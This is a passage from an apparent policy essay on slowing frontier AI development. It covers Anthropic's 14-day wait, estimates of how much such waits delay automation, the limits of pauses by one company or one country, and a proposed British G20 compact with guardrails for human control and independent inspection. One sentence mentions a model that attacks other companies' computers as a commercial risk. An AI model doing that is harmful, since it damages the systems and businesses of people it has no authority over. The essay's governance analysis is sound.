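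As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if a company kept this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait that applies to every model causes more delay than a longer one that happens once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland's figures are all medians of wide ranges.

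Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop.

The three delays refute the claim that no company can wait at all, but they are weak evidence that companies can keep waiting when competition is strong. Each company had commercial reasons for caution, since a model that attacks other companies' computers is bad for business and the theft of Anthropic's weights would seriously harm Anthropic's.

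### One company, one country and the G20

If the leading AI company stopped completely, it would delay equally capable AI only until its rivals caught up, which by Amodei's account usually takes a few months. If every American company stopped, the delay would be at most the American lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, or somewhat longer if Chinese companies have been learning from American work. This limit applies only to timing, and a leader can still use its lead to take precautions that make its own AI safer, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

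A company can also influence its rivals. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing test results. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because a rival gains most from ignoring a delay when everyone else observes it. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so the two companies at least agree that some limit is necessary. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to agree on one.

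One government could settle that disagreement for the companies within its borders. Amodei says that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. Lifland wants the government to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks the necessary delay is far longer than the American lead, so no purely national policy would be enough.

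The current attempt at something wider is British. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an agreement that Burnham wants to call the Manchester Compact:

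- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of the four restricts how fast anyone develops AI or what they may build. The compact would therefore target P(catastrophe if built) and leave P(built) roughly unchanged. Governments can promise that people will be able to step in, but researchers still have to find out how to make that possible. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

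The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes both the United States and China. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker between countries. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks an agreement, so a deal might commit members to very little.

An agreement that would greatly reduce risk but has a small chance of success can be worth about as much as a modest step that is certain. An agreement that would halve the illustrative risk of 0.18, but has only a 10 per cent chance of taking effect, lowers the expected risk by 0.009. A company that accounts for a quarter of the risk and reliably reduces its share by a fifth lowers it by the same amount. Pursuing one is no reason to neglect the other, and the company's step could improve the agreement's chances.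 Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. If evaluators can reliably detect a broken promise, governments will have less reason to fear that a rival is cheating.

The third guardrail, independent checking, could therefore matter most for a later pause, even though it doesn't slow anything down by itself. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A standard that gave foreign inspectors access to data centres would make a limit on training enforceable. If companies could choose their own inspectors instead, rivals would have little more than each company's word that it was complying.
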